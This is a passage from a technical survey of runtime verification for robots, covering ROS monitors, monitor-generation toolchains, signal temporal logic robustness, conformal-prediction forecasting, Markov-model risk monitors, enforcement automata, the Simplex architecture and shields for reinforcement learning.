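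Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One software package steers the base and another moves the arm, and neither takes full account of what the other is doing. They wrote three rules that connect the two:

- G (drive_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carrying)): the robot may start driving only if its arm is folded away or in a compact carrying position.
- G (arm_request → ¬driving): the arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
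- G (open_gripper_request → ¬driving): the gripper may not start to open while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre drive. After two metres, the gripper received a command to open. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but when the monitor was running, it rejected the command and the robot carried the box on towards its destination.

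These rules still allow the robot to drive while its arm is unfolding. Suppose the arm starts to unfold while the robot is standing still, which the second rule allows. If a request to drive then arrives while the arm is still close to its folded position, the first rule allows that too. A fourth rule, that the robot may not start driving while the arm is moving, would prevent this. Paltrinieri and Ferrando acknowledge the general problem that an action may satisfy the rules when it starts but lead to a violation later.

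Tests of the monitoring delay used a very short action that calculates a series of numbers. The median added time per action ranged from 5.5 milliseconds for the shortest series to 16.8 for the longest, and monitoring typically made a run 6.5 times slower. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with monitoring and 0.9 without it. A delay of 17 milliseconds is small for a drive that lasts several seconds, but it matters for a robot that starts many short actions.

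The tests ran one action at a time, with an oracle that approved everything. When several actions run at once, they share a single connection to the oracle, which handles one message at a time. Progress reports from one action could therefore delay the cancellation of another, and the tests did not measure this delay.

### From structured English to a monitor

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, which somebody must translate into formulas. NASA has developed a chain of three tools for this, which *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) extends to robots. The paper's example is a small quadcopter. Its motors draw more current in strong wind, and if this goes on too long, the quadcopter may not have enough energy to reach its destination. The requirement is that if a motor's current has been above a limit for 10 seconds while the wind speed is also above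 a limit, the current must fall to its limit or below within another 10 seconds.

1. The engineer enters the requirement in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English. Each sentence has fixed fields for when the rule applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, how soon that component must respond and what the response must be. FRET explains the meaning in words and diagrams, lets the engineer simulate it, and translates it into temporal logic with time limits.
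2. Ogma, the second tool, turns the formula into a specification for Copilot, a language for writing monitors.
3. Copilot generates a monitor in the programming language C that runs in a predictable amount of time. ROSRV's monitors give no such guarantee, because their handlers can contain any code.
4. Ogma also generates a ROS 2 node around the monitor. The node subscribes to the topics for current and wind speed, runs the monitor whenever a new value arrives, and publishes a message if the aircraft violates the requirement.

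The monitoring node only reports violations, so another part of the system, such as a fallback controller, has to respond. The node sends an empty message when it detects a violation and nothing otherwise. If it crashed, the rest of the aircraft couldn't distinguish the crash from a normal flight. A regular "still running" signal would remove this ambiguity.

The last step can also distort the time limits. Copilot's monitors measure time in steps, and the 2022 version of the node takes one step for each message it receives. If the motor reports its current 50 times a second and the wind sensor reports 10 times, the monitor takes 60 steps a second. A period of "10 seconds" that FRET translated into 10 steps would last a sixth of a second. Perez and colleagues planned to add an option to run the monitor on a fixed clock, which would solve this.

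### Checking the generated monitor

Even if the specification is right, the tool that turns it into C code may contain mistakes. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove after each translation that the C program behaves exactly as its Copilot specification requires. This is easier than proving that the translator handles every specification correctly. The team built CopilotVerifier in just under a year.

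One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It switches the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and off if it is above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form a stream, an endless sequence of values. The C program can't store an endless sequence, so it keeps five values and overwrites the oldest with each new one.

All five values start at 19.5. If the next reading is 38.2, the average becomes (4 × 19.5 + 38.2)/5 = 23.2, and the heating goes off. If the one after that is 5.9, the average is (3 × 19.5 + 38.2 + 5.9)/5 = 20.5, and neither command is sent.

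To show that the two versions agree for every possible series of readings, CopilotVerifier constructs a bisimulation, a step-by-step match between their states. It proves three things:

- The five stored values match the start of the stream before the first reading.
- If they match before a reading, they also match after it, whatever the reading is.
- At each step, either both versions switch the heating on or off, or neither does.

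The first two points form an argument by induction, so together they cover runs of any length. For the thermostat, this means checking 49 small logical statements with an automatic solver.

CopilotVerifier found several mistakes in Copilot, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, the C version of a function that returns the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, when the specification required 0. The developers have since corrected these mistakes.

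The proof assumes that the compiler works correctly, that CopilotVerifier's own models of both languages are accurate, and that the handlers don't overwrite the monitor's memory. Above all, CopilotVerifier doesn't check whether the specification is sensible. If someone typed 81 °C instead of 18 °C in the specification, it would still prove that the C program matched the specification.

### Monitors on aircraft and a space station

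NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked by CopilotVerifier on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous flight mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify putting the monitors on the aircraft, the team combined CopilotVerifier's proofs with random tests showing that the monitors didn't crash and used limited time and memory. This is good evidence that the monitors were safe to carry. Scott and colleagues don't report how often the monitors gave a warning or whether any warning prevented an accident.

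Some robots have too little spare computing power to run software monitors, and in other cases engineers may not want to disturb the existing software. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot that ran ROS on the International Space Station, had a fault that made its control system freeze and wait for instructions from Houston. According to Perez and colleagues, researchers adapted the R2U2 monitoring system to the robot by building the monitors into a configurable chip, and showed that monitors can identify faults in real time.

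RTLola, a language for stream-based monitors, can also produce such chips. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes one that compares two speed sensors. It reports a problem if the sensors disagree strongly three times in a row or too much on average over ten minutes. The monitor needs only 1,735 bits of memory. It draws at most 1.7 watts, and about a ten-thousandth of that when idle.

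RTLola guarantees that its monitors never run out of memory, but this limits what they can check exactly. For example, a rule might require an aircraft's pressure sensor to deliver between 9 and 11 readings in any one-second period. An exact monitor would have to store the time of every recent reading, and a faulty sensor might send any number of them. RTLola instead counts the readings once a second. If the sensor sends three readings in the first half of one second and seven in the second half, then seven and three in the next, each count is ten. The monitor raises no alarm, although 14 readings arrived within the one-second period in the middle.

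The monitor's placement also matters. On superARTIS, an autonomous aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, engineers placed it near the component that logs flight data. Schwenger recommends planning the placement early, because sending extra messages to a monitor added later may make a busy flight computer miss its deadlines, and the added weight and power use can invalidate earlier tests.

### What makes field testing hard

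Most of the evaluations above took place in simulation or on a single machine. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) reports that many developers prefer to experiment with real robots because simulators aren't realistic enough. But real surroundings are hard to predict, especially when they include people, and the robot's own actions change them. It is also often unclear what the robot should have done, so testers can't judge whether the behaviour they recorded was correct.

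Caldas and colleagues reviewed the research, searched 1,088 collections of ROS code for examples and drew up 20 guidelines. Several concern problems that also affected the tools above. Each node should have only one job, which makes it easier to test and monitor. Events need timestamps that never run backwards, even when the events come from different computers. Developers should provide a standard way to record and filter a node's internal data, although careless use can slow the robot, cause false alarms or create security holes.

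The evidence for these guidelines is moderate. Caldas and colleagues gathered about a thousand email addresses and advertised on the main ROS forum, but received only 55 answers to their questionnaires, some from researchers. The answers show whether people found the guidelines clear, useful and applicable, not whether robots became safer when teams followed them.

One guideline recommends including a way to inject faults. On the LandShark, a tester could have cut off the tilt messages while the gun was pointing in a safe direction, lowered the gun and sent a fire command. The monitor would have forwarded the command and the gun would have fired a paintball, exposing the outdated flag.

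## Measuring the margin of safety and predicting violations

Distances, speeds and deadlines change gradually, but a yes-or-no verdict changes only when a value crosses its limit, and by then the robot has already broken the rule. The flag in the LandShark's monitor was "true" both when the gun pointed at the horizon and when it was tilted to −0.44, just 0.01 from the limit. Similarly, if the hospital's delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, a yes-or-no monitor gives the same verdict at 5 metres as at 0.51.

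### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes quantities that vary over time, called signals. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as d ≥ 0.5 for a distance d in metres. It adds a time interval to each temporal operator of linear temporal logic. For example, G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5) requires the distance to stay at or above 0.5 metres for the next ten seconds. Because the interval ends, a monitor can give the verdict "satisfied" after ten seconds.

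STL also has a numerical measure, the robustness value, which shows how far a run is from breaking or meeting a requirement. The rules for calculating it follow the structure of the formula:

- **Comparison:** the value is the distance from the limit. For d ≥ 0.5, it is d − 0.5.
- **Not:** reverse the sign.
- **And:** take the smaller of the two values.
- **Or:** take the larger of the two values.
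- **Always:** take the smallest value in the interval.
- **Eventually:** take the largest value in the interval.

A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates it. Zero is the borderline.

Suppose the robot approaches a nurse and measures distances of 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 metres. The margins above the required 0.5 metres are 1.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The robustness value for "always" is the smallest margin, so the robot stayed far enough away by only 0.1 metres. Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) point out in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* that when the value is positive but small, a slight change in the robot's path might cause a violation. Here the verdict would still be correct if each reading were off by less than 0.1 metres, but a scanner that overestimates distances by 0.15 metres could hide a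 violation.

Suppose the robot also has to come within 0.7 metres of the nurse at some point, so that she can reach the medicine. The margins for this requirement are 0.7 − d, or −1.3, −0.7, −0.2 and 0.1. "Eventually" takes the largest, 0.1. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of their two margins, which are both 0.1. No run could have a larger margin, because the two requirements leave the robot a band only 0.2 metres wide in which to stop. A small margin can therefore come from tight requirements as well as from poor control.

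Engineers have to put margins with different units on a common scale before combining them, for example by dividing each by the amount they consider comfortable. Suppose the robot may go no faster than 0.8 metres a second and is moving at 0.75, so its speed margin is 0.05 metres a second. If its distance margin is 0.1 metres, the "and" rule would choose the speed margin because 0.05 is the smaller number, even though the units differ.

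The robustness value also doesn't directly measure how much time was left before a deadline. With a 0.3-second limit, a robot that stops 0.05 seconds after a warning can get the same value as one that stops after 0.29 seconds. To measure the time left, engineers can add a stopwatch signal and set a limit on its value. Researchers have also defined a temporal form of robustness, which measures how far the signal could shift in time before the verdict changed.

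Desai and colleagues used STL to check the assumptions behind a drone's verified planning software. The software assumes the drone stays within a set distance of the straight line to its next destination until it is close to that destination, and gets there in time. They used recorded flights to choose a realistic distance, and a monitor checked the assumption during flight. In simulation, the monitor detected cases in which the drone broke the assumption, so the earlier verification no longer applied.

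### Forecasting the rest of the run

The margin of 0.1 metres applies only to the run so far. The robot was still closing in when it took the last reading. If the next reading is 0.5 metres, the margin will be zero, and if it is 0.3 metres, the margin will be −0.2 metres.

Predictive monitoring forecasts the rest of a run, adds the forecast to the measurements already taken, and checks the combined record against the safety rule as if the whole run had happened. This can improve on a probability calculated before the run. If a robot keeps the required distance in 99% of runs, the first few seconds of a run may show whether it is one of the 1% in which the robot gets too close.

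*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works with any forecasting program. The researchers used an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. The network predicts the system's movements rather than whether the system will meet the requirement, so engineers can change the requirement without retraining the network.

The forecast may of course be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues therefore bound its error with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses the errors a predictor made on earlier cases:

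1. Record many runs under the conditions in which the robot will work. Train the predictor on some of them and set the rest aside as calibration runs.
2. Choose the moment at which the monitor will make its forecast, and an error level δ, such as 5%.
3. Cut off each calibration run at that moment and let the predictor forecast the rest. Calculate the predicted margin from the forecast and the actual margin from the full recording.
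4. Subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. The result is the run's error score, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
5. Sort the scores of the K calibration runs from smallest to largest. Calculate (K + 1)(1 − δ), round it up to a whole number p, and take the pth smallest score as the error bound C.
6. In a new run, calculate the predicted margin and subtract C. The actual margin will be at least this large with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

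With 99 calibration runs and an error level of 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score. If this score is 0.2 metres and the predicted margin in a new run is 0.3 metres, the guaranteed margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 metres. The robot will therefore stay at least 0.6 metres from the nurse with a probability of at least 95%.

If the predicted margin were only 0.15 metres, the result would be −0.05. The monitor could then no longer guarantee that the run would stay safe, but it wouldn't have shown that a violation would occur.

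The guarantee follows from ranking the new run's error score, which nobody can calculate until the run is over, together with the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it is no larger than C if its rank is 95 or lower. The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, though its larger errors lead to a larger C and a less useful monitor.

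Stricter guarantees require more calibration runs. If p is greater than K, there is no pth score to use, so an error level of 5% requires at least 19 runs and an error level of one in a million requires at least 999,999. Conformal prediction therefore has the same limitation as testing before release, since both need a very large number of runs to support a very low error rate.

### Tests on a simulated aircraft and car

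Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with an error level of 5%. The forecast error stayed within the bound in 96 of the 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor classified as safe met the altitude requirement.

They also tested two neural-network controllers that had to keep a simulated car in its lane through a long left turn. One rule limited how far the car could stray from the centre of the lane, and another required it to return promptly after a smaller deviation. Across the four combinations of controller and rule, the error stayed within the bound in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs. A result of 92 is consistent with a true rate of 95%, because samples of 100 vary by that much. The monitor wrongly passed at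 most two runs in each set of 100.

All of these tests used the same simulator for calibration and testing, so they confirm the mathematics under the conditions that it assumes.

The same work includes an indirect version, which puts an error bound on each forecast position instead of on the final margin, then calculates the worst-case margin within those bounds. This shows which part of a requirement is in danger and when, which can help a robot change its plan. But the method divides the permitted error rate among the forecast steps. With 200 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The car tests had only 200 calibration runs, so Lindemann and colleagues used the indirect version only on the aircraft.

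### An average over runs

The 95% is an average over many runs and may not apply to the one in progress. Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 deliveries, 900 of them through empty corridors and 100 through crowded ones. The guarantee allows the error bound to fail in about 50 deliveries, and all 50 could be in the crowded corridors. The bound would then fail in half of the crowded deliveries, where people are most likely to get hurt, while still holding in 95% of deliveries overall.

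The runs that a monitor approves can have a higher failure rate for the same reason. If the predicted margin exceeds C in only 100 of 1,000 runs, up to about 50 of those 100 could end in a violation. Lindemann and colleagues say that their probabilities are unconditional, but they state their result as a probability of at least 1 − δ "if" the predicted margin exceeds C, which is easy to misread as a guarantee about the approved runs.

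The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 calibration runs, the true success rate for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter form, in which the engineers also limit the chance that their calibration set gives a success rate below the target.

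Finally, the guarantee covers one forecast at a moment chosen in advance. If the monitor makes ten forecasts during a run, each with a 5% error level, up to half of all runs could contain at least one failed forecast. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates its failure detector on whole runs, since successive steps in a run resemble one another and treating each as another calibration example wouldn't help. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does something similar for a two-armed robot, by smoothing the scores and taking the highest one from each run.

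### When the conditions change

The argument about ranks works only if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable.

Suppose the hospital records its 99 calibration runs at night and then uses the robot during visiting hours. People move less predictably then, and the forecast error exceeds 0.2 metres in 20% of the daytime runs. The monitor still subtracts 0.2 metres and reports 95%, but the true figure is now 80%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change.

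Such changes are hard to avoid. *Foundational World Models* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the operator's behaviour among the causes, and concludes that its guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that robots with learned control are also sensitive to distribution shift. Engineers can even cause a shift when they use calibration results to widen a robot's safety margins, because the robot then moves differently. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction* warns that the original guarantee may no longer apply in that case.

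A small shift in the environment does limited damage to guarantees of this kind. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" when the environment shifts, but that is true only of a large shift. One measure of a shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different application, that a shift lowers the guaranteed probability by at most this distance. The same reasoning applies to robots, so a shift of 0.03 would reduce a 95% guarantee to 92% at worst.

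*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a monitoring method. The method assumes that the engineers know an upper limit ε on the distribution shift, rather than that conditions stay the same. To compensate for the shift, the monitor uses a higher-ranked error score. For total variation distance, the rank becomes (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

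With 99 calibration runs, a 5% error level and a shift of at most 0.03, the rank is 100 × 0.98 = 98. If the 98th smallest score is 0.35 metres, the predicted margin of 0.3 metres is no longer enough, because 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. At a shift of 0.04, the monitor has to use the largest of the 99 scores. At a shift of 0.05, which equals the error level, no amount of calibration data can give a finite bound.

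Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues first tested this on simulated F-16 altitudes by increasing the standard deviation of the random noise from 3 to 3.5 feet. They estimated the resulting shift at 0.142 and aimed for a guarantee of 80%. When they applied conformal prediction directly to the final margin, only the robust version reached 80%. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a box past a human inspector at a moderate speed and put it down at a target. They shifted the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions, and estimated the size of the shift at 0.051 for one version of the test and 0.076 for another.

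All three estimates are above 0.05, so the method couldn't have given a 95% guarantee with total variation distance in any of these tests. The changes in conditions were also small compared with those in a hospital corridor. The arm tests excluded runs where the arm failed to place the box, so they don't cover some of the failures that a monitor would most need to predict.

The limit on the shift is also hard to justify. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 runs from each set of conditions, and suggest that engineers can treat it as a tuning parameter. But a team with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly, and without them it would have to guess the limit. The robust method seems most useful between these extremes, when engineers have independent reasons to believe the shift is small. Rahaman and colleagues use a generative model to produce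 examples of new environments, and apply the robust correction only to the difference between the model and reality. They tested this only in simulation.

### Monitors with a Markov model

Other monitors use a probabilistic model of the system to estimate the danger in the current run. In a Markov model, the system moves between a finite number of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, the monitor receives only observations that depend on the state, such as noisy scanner readings.

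The monitor uses the observations so far to work out how likely each state is. It then weights the risk in each state by that probability. Suppose the hospital robot is approaching a doorway, and its readings make it 80% likely that nobody is behind the door and 20% likely that somebody is. The model puts the risk of a collision in the next 20 steps at 1% if nobody is there and 30% if somebody is. The overall risk is

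0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

If the alarm threshold is 5%, the monitor raises an alarm. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this figure accounts for what the monitor has observed in the current run. But, as with the models that fill gaps in a trace, its accuracy depends on the data behind the model, and there is the least data on rare situations.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each probability as a range. The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow as the learning program processes more runs. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges would give. If only a few training runs included people behind doors, the 30% in the example might become a range of 20% to 45%. With the other numbers unchanged, the monitor would report 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.098,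 or 9.8%.

The learning program also identifies observations that leave a large gap between the highest and lowest possible risk. It collects more runs from the situations that could have produced them, rather than from situations it has already learned well.

If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations and the exact model. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge on the true values as the amount of data grows without limit. They don't give a probability that the ranges contain the true values after a finite number of runs, so in practice the monitor could still report too little risk. The proof also requires engineers to list the right states in advance. If the list for the hospital robot leaves out people on trolleys, more data won't add them.

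### How the learned models performed

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated problems, including an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, two robots that must not collide, and a game of snakes and ladders. On most problems they used 500 test traces and repeated the learning ten times.

In the tests with up to about 2,000 states, the monitors with ranges caught at least as many dangerous runs as the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. The only exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers had withheld some of the variables that define the state. The monitors with ranges raised false alarms only slightly more often than the ideal monitor.

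Ordinary hidden Markov models, which use single probabilities instead of ranges, did worse. In one of the two-robot problems, they underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, though mostly by a little. The errors were larger in a problem designed to include very rare situations. In that problem, some ordinary models rated high-risk traces as low-risk because they had learned from too few examples, while the monitors that used ranges overestimated the risk because their ranges were wide.

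The monitors with ranges also clearly outperformed a conformal method, though not the one Lindemann and colleagues developed. It was an earlier neural-network method for systems without randomness, and Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to the randomness in their test problems. Those problems also had a finite list of states that the learning program usually knew, which favours Markov models. The results therefore don't show which approach would work better on a real robot. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes a Markov model that predicts unsafe behaviour by language-model agents.

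Larger problems remain difficult. In a landing problem with 10,760 states, every learned monitor's results were far from the ideal, perhaps because dangerous runs were rarer. A version with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. In the two-robot problem with 2,161 states, learning the ranges took about 110 seconds, and each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary hidden Markov model. The hospital robot would travel 16 millimetres while waiting for each estimate, which is acceptable at its speed. But a model of a busy corridor would probably need far more than 2,161 states.

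## Acting on an alarm: blocking, correcting and switching to a backup

When a monitor reports a 9.8% risk of collision, the robot keeps moving until something acts on the report. A monitor can detect a violation just by observing events, but enforcing a rule requires stopping or replacing an action before it takes effect, which BusMOP's monitor couldn't do.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) judge enforcement by two standards. A monitor is sound if all the behaviour it allows obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves the system's behaviour essentially unchanged when the system would have obeyed the rule anyway. A device that permanently cuts the power to a robot's motors is sound for most rules about driving into people, but it is not transparent because it also stops the robot from moving safely.

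### Halting a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can achieve if it can only halt a program. He described such monitors as security automata, diagrams of states and arrows much like the monitors for temporal logic. Before each step of the program, the monitor checks whether its current state has an arrow for that step. If it does, the step goes ahead and the monitor follows the arrow. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

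In one of Schneider's examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and another for "file read", and the second has no arrow for *send*, so sending is not allowed there. The definition of *send* has to cover every way the program could send a message. Similarly, a monitor that checks a robot's motor commands has to cover every way they can arrive, including through a forgotten maintenance port.

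Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a run break the rule even if a later step might repair the violation. For example, after a customer pays, a monitor can block an online shop from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets served, because the shop's program may stop first.

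Halting the program also can't enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. The time limit makes this a safety property, as it did for the hospital lift, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. The hospital robot's 0.3-second deadline for sending *stop* has the same problem as the limit in seconds. A monitor can detect that the steering computer has missed the deadline, but halting that computer won't send the command.

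Schneider saw "no impediments" to using security automata in safety-critical systems. That seems right for rules about what software may do, but terminating a program may not stop a moving machine. If a monitor terminates the steering program while a robot is travelling at 0.8 metres a second, the wheels may keep turning at the last commanded speed, so the monitor has to send its own command to stop the robot.

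### Holding back, replacing and adding actions

Ligatti and colleagues defined the edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. ROSRV's monitor suppressed actions when it dropped the LandShark's fire commands. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor for ROS 2 does both by withholding a forbidden goal and sending a rejection in its place.

Much of an edit automaton's extra power comes from being able to wait. Suppose the delivery robot's software withdraws drugs from the pharmacy's stock record, and a nurse's signature must eventually follow every withdrawal:

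G (withdraw → F sign)

The signature rule has the same form as the requirement that the lift eventually comes, on which no monitor can ever reach a verdict. A monitor can still enforce the signature rule by holding back each withdrawal while reporting to the robot's software that it has gone through. When the nurse signs, the monitor sends the withdrawals and the signature to the stock record together. If she never signs, the withdrawals never reach the record. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

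A monitor that can only halt the program can't do this. If it halts at the first withdrawal, it also blocks runs in which the nurse would have signed a minute later. If it lets the withdrawal through, the signature may never come.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce the rules they call infinite renewal properties, except those that a computer can't check or that a program breaks by doing nothing. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an endless run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. In the pharmacy, the beginnings that satisfy the rule are those with no signature outstanding. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property.

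A monitor can't enforce every requirement by holding actions back. Suppose each withdrawal needs its own signature, and the robot always makes a new withdrawal before the nurse has signed for the last one. Every signature arrives eventually, but at least one is always outstanding, so the monitor would hold back an endless series of proper withdrawals.

The theory also assumes that the monitor can report an action as done while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for email, because a monitor can't wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. It also fails for actions whose effect depends on their timing. Motor commands have both problems. The steering software depends on the scanner readings changing once the wheels turn, and a *drive* command that arrives two seconds late may send the robot into somebody who wasn't there before. A monitor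 on a robot therefore has to pass, drop or replace each physical action immediately. Holding actions back works better for purely digital ones, including some tool calls made by language-model agents.

### The Simplex architecture

If a monitor drops a dangerous command, something still has to decide what the robot does instead. In the Simplex architecture, that is the job of a second controller. The architecture has three parts:

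- The **high-performance controller** normally runs the machine. It may be a neural network or some other program that nobody has been able to verify.
- The **fallback controller** is simple enough to verify. On a wheeled robot, it might only brake in a straight line.
- The **decision module** determines which of the two is in charge, and engineers must verify it too.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller before a violation occurs. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it meets all the safety constraints, and recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from that state, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A robot moving at 2 metres a second towards a wall half a metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything. But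 if it can't stop within half a metre, the state isn't recoverable, and switching to the fallback controller will only reduce the force of the collision.

### When the robot has to brake

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres a second towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its braking distance is

2² / (2 × 1) = 2.0 metres.

This would be the right switching distance if the decision module checked continuously and the brakes responded instantly. Suppose instead that up to 0.2 seconds can pass between a check that leaves the high-performance controller in charge and the brakes' response to the next check. At constant speed, the robot travels another 0.4 metres in that time, which increases the switching distance to 2.4 metres.

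But nobody has verified the high-performance controller, so the calculation has to assume that it does the worst thing it can. If it can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, then:

- The robot travels 2 × 0.2 + ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.42 metres during the delay.
- Its speed rises to 2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 metres a second.
- From that speed, it needs 2.2² / (2 × 1) = 2.42 metres to brake.

The total is 2.84 metres, so the decision module must switch as soon as a check finds the obstacle closer than that. With a threshold of 2.0 metres, the robot could hit the obstacle at about 1.3 metres a second, and with 2.4 metres, at about 0.9 metres a second.

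For a speed v, a delay τ, a maximum acceleration a and a braking rate b, the switching distance is

D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b).

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

The margin has to cover the calculation's other assumptions too. In the worst case, the robot takes 2.4 seconds to stop, including the delay. A person walking towards it at 1 metre a second covers 2.4 metres in that time, which increases the switching distance to 5.24 metres. The margin also has to allow for errors in the measured distance, and this allowance is harder to set when the measurement comes from a neural network.

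### Returning control

Suppose the brakes come on when the robot is 2.83 metres from the obstacle. After 0.2 seconds, it has slowed to 1.8 metres a second and is 2.45 metres away. At that speed, the switching distance is only 2.38 metres, so under the same rule control would return to the high-performance controller. The robot could then accelerate, and the decision module would soon have to brake again. This rapid alternation, called chattering, wears out brakes and can make a robot's movements hard for people nearby to predict.

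The rule for switching back to the main controller has to be stricter than the rule for switching to the fallback. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits for a set period, called a dwell time, before handing control back, so that the machine has time to settle under the fallback controller.

Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, in *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, tried this kind of switching on a drone that had to visit four points repeatedly. They first used only an untrusted third-party controller that aims for speed. On fast turns, the drone overshot and its path ran into obstacles. They then added a monitor that predicted when the drone might leave a tube-shaped zone around its planned path, and a recovery procedure that steered it back towards the middle. On the flight they illustrate, the recovery procedure took over several times and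 returned control each time, and the drone completed its mission. The untrusted controller flew most of the route, as the design intends. This single flight shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't establish how often it would fail.

### Does the fallback need a proof?

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One requires extensive verification of the fallback controller, the monitor and the decision logic, so that the high-performance controller needs less. The other does not assume a verified fallback.

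*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Before accepting a command from the high-performance controller, the decision module checks a complete plan made up of that command and the manoeuvre the fallback controller proposes to follow it. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the command. If not, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that passed. The fallback controller can make bad proposals without causing an accident, because the machine never follows a plan that failed the check.

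In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on the check instead of the fallback controller, and the check needs an accurate model of the aircraft, enough computing power to finish in time, and a safe plan to start with. This approach works well when the fallback controller performs well but is hard to analyse, whereas for a robot that only needs to brake, it is easier to verify the brakes.

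### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards which ones work. It can learn that an action is dangerous by causing an accident, which is acceptable in a computer game but not in a hospital. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting a component called a shield between the learner and its surroundings. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic and supply a simplified model of the surroundings, and an algorithm generates the shield from both.

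The algorithm treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move. It finds the states from which the learner can follow the rules forever, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to those states.

Suppose a learner controls the inlet valve of a water tank that holds 100 litres. With the valve open, the level can rise by 2 litres a second, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. If the learner opens the valve at 95 litres, the level may reach 101 litres before the valve can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 94 litres.

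A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace the learner's choice afterwards, only if that choice is unsafe. The second kind of shield is an edit automaton with a model of the future, which a plain monitor of past events doesn't have.

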